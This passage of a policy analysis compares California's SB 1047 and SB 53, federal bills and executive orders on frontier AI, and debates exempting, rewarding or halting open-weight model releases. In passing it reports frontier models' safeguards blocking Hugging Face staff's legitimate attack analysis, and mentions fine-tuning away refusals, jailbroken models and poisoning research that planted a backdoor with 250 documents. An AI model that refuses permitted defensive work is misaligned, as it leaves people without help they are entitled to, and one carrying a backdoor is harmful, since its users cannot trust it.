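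| **Independent audit** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Cyberattack by a person following a model's precise instructions** | Covered, if it hits critical infrastructure and causes mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Largely outside the definition of catastrophic risk |
| **Theft of weights** | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
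| **Maximum fine** | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that only just met the bill's cost threshold could have been fined about $10 million for a first offence, ten times the cap in SB 53. But SB 1047 reserved fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that was careless without causing either would have faced only a court order, according to *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the bill by the blogger Zvi.

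Open-model developers objected to the shutdown duty, saying that nobody can switch off a file on someone else's computer. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who later co-led the California Report, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that people would hesitate to build on open models if they feared that a "kill switch" could delete them. The bill as passed limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer". Larkfield would have needed a way to shut down its hosted service, but not the copies people downloaded in September. The amendment let open developers comply, but the duty then gave no protection against weights that were already public.

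Li also argued that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that it is unfair to hold the original developer liable for what others do with it. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this objection. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill as of July 2024 required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model or derivative. The final text required "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard based on the developer's conduct rather than the outcome.

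The final bill also treated anyone who fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, as the developer of a new model. That is a quarter of the computing power Larkfield used to train its model, and far more than anyone needs to remove the refusals. Larkfield would therefore have remained responsible for considering the danger that someone would remove them. Its tests would have had to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

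SB 53 has no category of derivative models, and Larkfield owes no report when a stranger fine-tunes its weights. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the Assembly committee that the bill should address open-source models and state explicitly that a developer's duties don't extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified.

**The ban on risky releases.** Companies that released open models, including Meta, warned that SB 1047 would discourage them from doing so. An open developer would have had to judge the risk correctly the first time, allowing for everything that others might turn the model into, whereas a closed developer could correct a mistake. The amendments helped a little by excluding harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's release did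 not contribute. But the ban stayed in the final bill, and open-model developers escaped it only because the governor vetoed the bill.

### The veto message and SB 53

Newsom (2024) did not mention open models in his veto message. His main complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even if no one used it in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

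SB 53 doesn't resolve the complaint about size, because it keeps the same compute threshold and reserves most of its duties for large developers. The trade associations raised this complaint when they opposed the bill, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues the opposite, that frontier laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The threshold may matter less in a disclosure law. If it is set in the wrong place, the public misses some information or a company writes an unnecessary report, but nobody has to withhold a harmless model.

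SB 53 also lost much of its power to check what developers say, through changes that the Assembly committee lists as concessions to opponents. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to update by regulation who the bill covered. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors, including many of the outsiders who test models, from the whistleblower protections. They also made the assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

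SB 53 is weaker than the TIME proposal in several ways. It protects some whistleblowers and requires summaries of risk assessments, which are a less thorough version of safety cases. It doesn't require developers to publish the principles they train their models to follow, or to tell the public when they have built something new and powerful but not yet released it.

### Compelled disclosure and bans on publication

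The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Disclosure laws compel speech, and bans on publishing weights may restrict it.

The leading case on disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the services on offer, if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to stay within these limits. The Supreme Court tightened them in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled that California probably could not make pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded abortions.

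In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California decided two cases that are closer to SB 53. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a rule that made online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court thought both laws forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

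An opponent of SB 53 could argue that "catastrophic risk" is also a matter of opinion. California could reply that the law concerns weapons, deaths and property damage rather than offensive speech, and that a developer's description of its own procedures is factual. The second reply works well for the framework, which lets the developer describe whatever approach it takes, and for basic facts such as the release date. The summaries of risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge, because an assessment involves judgement. Courts also haven't settled how far *Zauderer* applies outside advertising.

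A dispute over another California law, AB 2013, shows how a challenge to SB 53 might go. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. SB 53 took effect on schedule.

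A ban on publishing weights would raise the separate question of whether publishing them counts as speech at all. The closest cases concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. A panel of the appeals court that covers California ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

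*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to a government that wants to restrict weights. A magazine had posted a program on its website that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that code can be speech, but upheld an order to take the program down because the law targeted the program's function rather than any ideas it expressed. Such a law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden much more speech than necessary.

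Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because no person writes them and nobody can understand a model by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers study weights and learn from them, and publishing them is one way to share a scientific result. If courts treat weights as speech, they would probably look at what the weights do, as in *Corley*, and might uphold a narrow ban aimed at a demonstrated danger. They would be more likely to strike down a general licensing system that gave officials wide discretion.

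SB 1047 required no licence, but a court order against an upload would have stopped publication in advance. Disclosure laws avoid this problem because developers can still publish their weights. This makes them easier to defend in court, although the 2024 decisions show that a legislature can't require every statement it might want.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's first year, now almost over, offers a limited test of the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Yet when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would make binding.

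A company that keeps two documents can put firm promises in a voluntary policy and looser descriptions in the framework the law requires. If it then breaks a promise in the policy, it may not have violated its framework. The Attorney General could argue that the policy is part of the framework, and a court might agree, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could also rely on the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says about how it manages these risks, including in a voluntary policy.

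The most prominent alleged violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level, in case the model pursued aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods.

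This episode supports part of the case for disclosure. An outside group could compare a company's promise with its conduct, and the company had to answer in public. A year earlier, California had no frontier law on which to base the same complaint. But the episode also shows a weakness in the argument that published commitments are easy to enforce. OpenAI wrote the commitment and then offered its own interpretation of it. A court would have to decide what the words mean, and a company that wants to avoid the next dispute can write a vaguer framework.

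A watchdog's accusation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, and only the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until January 2027, so the public has had to judge the first year mostly from what companies and their critics chose to publish.

Critics of disclosure say developers are writing their own standards, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little. Publicity may lead them to promise more, because customers, journalists and competitors can see who has promised less. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", but expect it only if outsiders also verify what the companies say.

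*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and outsiders are right to doubt companies that check "their own homework". It calls for independent auditors to see confidential material and judge companies against industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani are among the many co-authors, although the paper cautions that authorship doesn't mean agreement with every claim. Its recommendations would spread audits through accreditation, insurance and government purchasing, without requiring a regulator to approve each release.

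## The case for exempting or protecting open-weight models

Disclosure rules leave developers free to publish weights, but some supporters of open models want the law to exempt these models from duties that apply to closed ones, or to reward companies that release open weights. They argue that open models bring public benefits that closed models can't, and that even light rules could reduce their supply.

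### The July 2026 letter

The best-known statement of these benefits is a three-page open letter of July 24, 2026, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. They asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

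The July 24 letter doesn't mention China, but its timing was deliberate. Four days earlier, news had emerged that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. More than 200 startups had already written to the government to oppose a ban, as The Indian Express reported in *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

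Many signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and software companies want cheap models to build on. Tom's Hardware said that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although this is questionable for Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. By August 3 the list had grown to more than 270 names. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

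Companies that make their money from closed models could sign the letter because signing it commits them to little. The signatories oppose bans and early restrictions, but they don't ask Congress to exempt open models from disclosure or testing, and they count "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" among the advantages of openness. A company could sign the letter and also support California's SB 53 without contradicting itself.

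### What users and researchers gain

The company behind a closed model sets the price and chooses who can use it. Once a model's weights are public, any firm with servers can offer it. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that competition among these firms pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The letter's signatories add that businesses can use small, specialised models for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest problems.

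Users of open models also depend less on one supplier. When the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026, at least some customers lost access to them. Developers' inability to recall released weights is a safety problem, but it also means that a business that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

Open weights can protect privacy too. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. To use a hosted model, it usually has to send the records to another company and rely on a contract to protect them.

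Researchers can do more with weights than with a hosted service. They can measure what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, retrain it to see which safeguards survive, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A company can replace or retire its hosted model at any time, and outside researchers can then no longer check earlier results.

The letter's signatories also say that openness can improve security, as it has for open-source software, but the comparison is only partly valid. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can read the faulty lines, correct them and send the correction to everyone who uses the program. Flaws in a model's weights can't be fixed this way, and the signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

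Supporters of open-weight models have a stronger argument about defence against cyberattacks. Safeguards that stop attackers can also stop defenders, because both ask the same questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Manhattan Institute, Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own servers.

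Open weights aren't the only way to solve this problem. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers and the government can choose "trusted partners" to get early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. This could work for a power company or a large bank, but a small company under attack may not be on the list of partners, which the government hasn't published.

### Chinese models and American influence

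The most influential argument in Washington has been about China. If American companies stop releasing good open models, developers can use Chinese ones, and many already do. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute. Open models would still be available if the United States banned releasing weights, and the ban would mainly change who made them.

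The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made a version of this argument, saying that open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It left the decision to release weights to the developer, but said the federal government should create a supportive environment for open models. It mostly recommended practical measures, such as making it easier for startups and academics to buy computing power without long contracts.

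The Manhattan Institute argues that it matters which country's models people use. Chinese law obliges the country's developers to cooperate with state intelligence. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics such as Tibet. The Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

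This argument fits awkwardly with the broader defence of openness. Fortune (2026) observed that China's leader, Xi Jinping, was using much the same language about openness and restriction as the letter's signatories, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called Chinese open models "excellent". Good Chinese models should be welcome to people who value open weights for competition or privacy, but not to people who worry about Chinese influence.

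The China argument is a good reason to let American companies publish weights, and perhaps to subsidise those companies, but a weaker reason to excuse them from describing their tests. A buyer who distrusts Chinese models would probably like to see evidence that an American one is safer.

### Marginal risk

NTIA's July 2024 report, which came out of the consultation under the 2023 executive order, offers a more general test for when to restrict weights. The test considers marginal risk, which is the risk that making a model's weights widely available adds beyond the risk from closed models and other existing technologies. It weighs the benefits of release in the same way.

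Larkfield's model is good at finding exploitable flaws in software, but that alone doesn't show that publishing its weights would add much danger. An attacker may already be able to find the same flaws with another open model, a jailbroken hosted model or ordinary security tools. The marginal risk is the harm that would happen only because Larkfield published its weights, including any harm that becomes cheaper or easier to cause. Defenders can use the weights too, so the calculation has to include the attacks they prevent.

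In its report, NTIA concluded that the evidence available in 2024 didn't justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to collect evidence about risks, evaluate it against agreed indicators and act if the results warranted it. Because this left later restrictions possible, the report doesn't support a permanent exemption. Its conclusion is also now more than two years old.

NTIA's advice also gives open models no special protection from disclosure. A government can't monitor risks without information, and NTIA recommended that the government encourage, standardise and, if appropriate, compel audits and transparency for foundation models. NTIA's defence of open weights is the leading federal one, and its position on disclosure is closer to SB 53 than to exempting open models from that law.

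Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss how much risk builds up over a series of releases. Suppose five developers release models in turn, each 10% better at finding flaws than the best open model so far. Each release adds little risk, but the fifth model is about 61% better than the one they started from, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with the best open model at a fixed date as well as with the latest one, although that would penalise whoever released last.

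Timing is a harder problem, because the government may get clear evidence of harm only after the weights are public. Defenders of open models can reply that if officials discover a dangerous ability in a closed model, they have some time to prepare before an open model has it. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. But the estimate for 2025 was six to ten months, so that time is getting shorter.

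### Exempting open models from disclosure: H.R. 8094

A bipartisan bill in Congress, H.R. 8094, would exempt some open models from disclosure altogether. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs unveiled it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The text Beyer posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would give the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules for foundation models.

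The rules would require companies to summarise the sources of their training data and describe each model's purposes, foreseen risks and training compute. Companies would also have to explain how they monitor and respond to incidents, and report each model's evaluation results, including those on questions about weapons and cybersecurity. These requirements are broader than those in the state laws, which concentrate on catastrophic risk.

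A company would fall under the bill if it provides a foundation model that meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or similar interests, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- it has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if users typically download it once;
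- its training used more than 10^26 operations.

The first condition could cover many open models, because anyone can modify them. The bill also has no revenue threshold, so a small company whose model meets one of the conditions would get guidance and a three-month grace period but would then have to follow the rules. The exemption therefore matters more than it would in California, where only large frontier developers have to provide risk summaries.

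The exemption is one sentence long and covers any "fully open-source model", a term the bill never defines. It isn't clear whether a model with public weights but secret training data would qualify. The word "fully" suggests it wouldn't. The bill is mainly about training data, so it would be odd to exempt a developer that reveals nothing about its data.

The download condition also suggests that the bill covers open-weight models, but less strongly. If every downloadable model were exempt, there would be no reason to count downloads. But some companies publish weights under licences that restrict how people use them, and Congress might have wanted to cover only those models. The condition therefore shows that the bill must cover some open-weight models, but not which ones.

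Under the most natural reading, Larkfield would have to make the disclosures after posting its weights, because it kept its data secret. If it also published its data and code under an open licence, the model would be exempt, although it would be just as good at finding software flaws. Few large companies are likely to do this. Several AI companies already face lawsuits over copyrighted training material, and publishing the data would help the people suing them far more than publishing a summary would.

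The bill has no clause that displaces state law. Unless a court found a conflict between the two, even a fully open model above the compute threshold would need a transparency report in California.

The European Union's AI Act also has an exemption for open-source general-purpose models, but it draws the lines differently.

| | H.R. 8094 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Which models qualify** | "Fully open-source" models, with no definition | Models under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information on architecture and use |
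| **Public weights, secret data** | Probably not exempt | Exempt, if the licence qualifies |
| **Duties the exemption lifts** | All disclosures under the bill | Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model |
| **Duties that remain** | None under the bill | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| **Most powerful models** | Exempt if fully open-source | Not exempt if they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |

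The EU gives open developers relief from paperwork, but takes most of it away when a model becomes powerful enough to pose serious risks. Larkfield trained its model with 12 times the EU's compute threshold, so the model would get no exemption there however much Larkfield published. H.R. 8094 would instead excuse even the most powerful model if its developer was open enough. The EU's approach is better suited to catastrophic risk, because publishing a model's data doesn't make the model less capable.

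### Exempting open models from federal testing

Open models are already exempt from the unpublished federal testing scheme. The June 2026 order directs officials to set classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention open weights, so the exemption comes from the framework that officials wrote afterwards.

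Industry had already softened the order. An earlier draft gave the government access for 90 days, which the final version cut to a maximum of 30, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to the president, said the change would let companies take part without delaying their releases. He expected the scheme to apply only to models with a marked increase in cyber capabilities.

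Officials presented the framework to leading AI companies at the White House on August 4. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that companies would submit models close to launch, and the government would keep them in high-security environments and log all access in detail. Even a company's employees might have limited access during the review. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it didn't clearly define either criterion.

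News reports described the exemption in three ways:

- According to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, which carried a Reuters story, the government would not test open-weight models at all.
- Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described an exemption for open models made by American companies.
- The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story, emphasised the Chinese ones.

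These accounts are probably compatible. Xinhua reported that the scheme applied only to closed American models. If so, it would exempt all open models, whichever country they come from, and the reporters stressed different consequences of this. Such an exemption gives American open models an advantage over American closed ones, but not over their Chinese competitors.

No reversal seems to have become public since August. But officials could change an unpublished framework in another private meeting, and the June order says it creates no legally enforceable rights, so developers can't rely on this exemption as they could on a statute.

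The exemption is also an unusual kind of benefit, because the tests are voluntary. It saves open developers from a possible 30-day wait and from pressure to take part. Some people in the industry told reporters that skipping the review would be risky, so that pressure is real. But Nolan found that some open developers saw the exclusion as a disadvantage. Customers might prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed, and companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. The government could address this complaint by letting open developers submit their models voluntarily.

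The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Larkfield can't correct a mistake once people have downloaded its weights, so an early test would be more useful for its September release than for its March one. The best defence of the exemption relies on marginal risk. Officials will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities some months earlier, so they might learn little from testing every open model that follows. This argument holds only while open models are less capable than the leading closed ones.

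National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross gave a different reason for avoiding strict rules, saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of going through the necessary process. He also said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play. The speed of progress is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to early testing, which officials can update as models change.

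In their September accord with the president, six technology companies agreed to set up internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

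Neither law firm mentions an exemption for open models, and two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, publish model weights. Most of the accord would work for an open release. A board committee can question the decision to publish, and an auditor can check the controls that applied during training. The exception is monitoring after deployment, which developers can't do for downloaded copies.

### Rewarding release

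Leading AI developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate on security threats such as the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to companies that release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

The schedule matters because American companies now release open models irregularly, so developers who build on them can't plan ahead. The safe harbor probably has some value to the companies because, according to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

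This proposal protects open models, but a company would have to submit its model to an independent evaluator before release, which neither SB 53 nor the White House framework requires for open weights. If the model failed, the company presumably wouldn't have to publish it. That would give the evaluator some power over the release, but only because the company had agreed to the deal.

The difficulty is finding models that are good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and different enough from the company's best products not to undermine them. The Institute thinks such models exist but admits the range may be narrow. It could narrow further if Chinese models improve quickly, since an American company would have to release something more capable to compete. A fixed schedule could then pressure evaluators to pass a doubtful model, so they would need to be independent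 of both the company and the officials who want American models to win.

### Why public weights don't replace disclosure

Critics of exemptions reply that a developer can publish its weights without revealing anything about how it tested them. Someone who downloaded Larkfield's model couldn't learn by examining it whether the company had tried to remove the model's refusals, what happened when it tried, or whether an employee had advised against the release.

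Outsiders can run their own tests, but only after the release, when the results can no longer affect the decision to release the model. Most outsiders also lack the means to run some tests. A university computer science department can measure how well a model writes code, but it probably doesn't have the biologists or the restricted information needed to judge whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

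The Manhattan Institute unintentionally strengthens this reply when it warns that users can't verify how a Chinese developer trained its model. It cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in a language model. Users face the same problem with an American model whose training data is secret. Public weights don't give them a reliable way to find a backdoor. Publishing the data would help, but it wouldn't reveal what the developer's own tests had found.

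Defenders of open models can fairly answer that a developer's report may be selective, and that independent tests of the weights are better evidence. With a closed model, the public often has little except the developer's report. But this is an argument for having both the report and the weights. If Larkfield reports that its model failed to produce working attacks on power-grid software, researchers who have the weights can repeat the test and publish their results if they differ.

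## The case for a power to delay or stop a release

When a developer publishes a transparency report on release day, the public can learn what the model might do, but the developer has already decided to release it. For open weights, that is too late to correct a mistake, so some lawmakers, advocates and developers want a public authority that can act before the weights are uploaded.

### Why disclosure might come too late

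The argument for this power depends on four claims: that nobody can recall published weights, which defenders of open models also accept; that an open model could become dangerous enough for this to matter; that tests can reveal the danger before release; and that a developer might release the model anyway. All four have to be true. If tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, an official who reads the results will be guessing just as much as the developer. If developers reliably hold back dangerous models on their own, the power is unnecessary.

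Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, doubts that they will. He said in October that voluntary safeguards would not be enough because there was too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem," according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Suppose Larkfield's tests in August go badly and it postpones the upload. If a competitor posts an equally capable model in October, Larkfield has lost users and the public is no safer. A binding rule solves this problem, but only among the companies it can reach.

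Some developers agree. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible frontier legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes mandatory risk assessments before companies train or internally deploy advanced models, evaluators embedded in the companies, and independent testing backed by government authority to block unsafe models. Amodei wants mandatory review of both open and closed models, but opposes a blanket ban on open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if review slowed competitors that give their models away. That is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but it doesn't make the argument about timing wrong.

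Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wants binding rules for frontier models during development, before deployment and afterwards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further, with a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Supporters of a power to delay or stop releases therefore disagree about whether officials should judge each model individually or ban a whole category in advance.

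### An export rule that left open weights out

The federal government has already tried a standing control on model weights, but it didn't apply to published weights. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some transfers involving close allies. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one.

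Under this rule, Larkfield might have needed a licence in June to copy its weights to a customer's server abroad, but in September it could have posted the same file publicly without one. The rule was meant to keep the strongest closed models away from rival states, and an export licence can't do that once anyone can download the file. The department also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. But the rule couldn't solve the timing problem, because a developer could escape it by publishing the weights.

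On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime.

A year later the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. The law would be even more awkward to use on open models, because U.S. export regulations generally don't control material that is already public.

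### What the FRONTIER Act would require at release

A House bill would combine disclosure with an emergency power to stop a release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

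A gap in the state laws probably lets Larkfield post its weights in September without a second report. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would close that gap. The bill requires a report for a model that is new or includes a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. It gives "releasing a model weight" as an example, so Larkfield would have to publish a new report in September.

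However, the change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could argue that its March assessment was enough. That argument would be weak, because the model's safety in March depended partly on a filter that downloaders don't have. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for deciding such cases.

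The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is also better suited to Larkfield's model. Its clause on expert help includes a "cyber weapon", which the state laws leave out. The clause could therefore cover a criminal gang that uses the model's help to build one, even if people direct the attack throughout. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so Larkfield could dispute whether a working exploit for one program counts.

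Developers would have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt, which California's law does not require. This would give officials a chance to respond before the thieves publish the weights.

But the developer could still publish its report when it deploys the model, and a better report doesn't help much if the weights are released the same day.

### How an emergency order would work

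Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. To do so, the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk, the Secretary would seem to have to show only that the risk is imminent, not that an attack or other disaster is about to happen. A court might interpret "imminent" more strictly.

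The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

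An order can be limited to particular users, purposes or "channels of access", and can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could forbid Larkfield from posting its weights but let it keep running the hosted service with the filter on. Every order must state the conditions for ending it and, if the developer could remove the danger, the steps for doing so.

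Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This is sensible for a hosted model but risky for weights, because a developer that knows an order is coming could publish them first. The bill lets the Secretary skip notice when the danger leaves no time for it, and a planned upload might often qualify.

A more serious weakness is that nobody has to warn the Secretary before a developer uploads a model. The bill would create independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that would assess a developer's risk management at least every six months. If one of them found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only "very large" developers (those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years)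 would have to hire one. If Larkfield is smaller than that, officials would depend on its confidential risk summaries, the March report, a worried employee or a public announcement, and might not hear of the release until the model was available to download.

The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment from a very large developer at any time, including after a substantial modification. But an assessment demanded after a model's weights are released would come too late to stop the release.

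### One order before the upload and one after it

Suppose Larkfield announces in August that it will post its weights on September 15. On September 1, the Secretary serves a provisional order that forbids the upload but allows the filtered service to continue. Nobody outside the company has the weights yet, so the order has to stop only Larkfield.

On September 3, Larkfield asks for a hearing, so the Secretary must decide by October 3. If the Secretary upholds the order that day, it lasts at most another seven days unless a final order replaces it. The Secretary issues the final order on October 5. It expires on January 3 unless the Secretary renews it, and a federal court in Washington, D.C. can review it in the meantime. Larkfield faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day if it publishes despite the order, and people who wilfully break it can go to prison for up to 10 years.

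Now suppose the Secretary learns about the model late and serves the order on October 1, after thousands of people have downloaded it. The order binds Larkfield, its affiliates and their successors. It also binds anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Federal courts use nearly the same phrase for injunctions, where it covers accomplices but not people who act independently.

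The website that hosts Larkfield's page would probably have to take the page down once it had notice, since it helps Larkfield distribute the model. A university that downloaded the file in September isn't helping Larkfield, so it can keep running the model, and nothing in section 8 requires it to delete its copy. If a stranger reposts the weights on another website, that website could argue that it is working with the stranger and not with Larkfield.

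The bill extends an order to models made by changing the original weights, including by fine-tuning, compressing or merging them. The order also covers models developed after it that learn in substantial part from the original's outputs or weights. Larkfield therefore couldn't evade the order by posting a slightly altered version, or a smaller model trained on the original's answers. But a separate paragraph lists the people an order binds, and they don't include a stranger who fine-tunes a downloaded copy, even though the order covers the resulting model.

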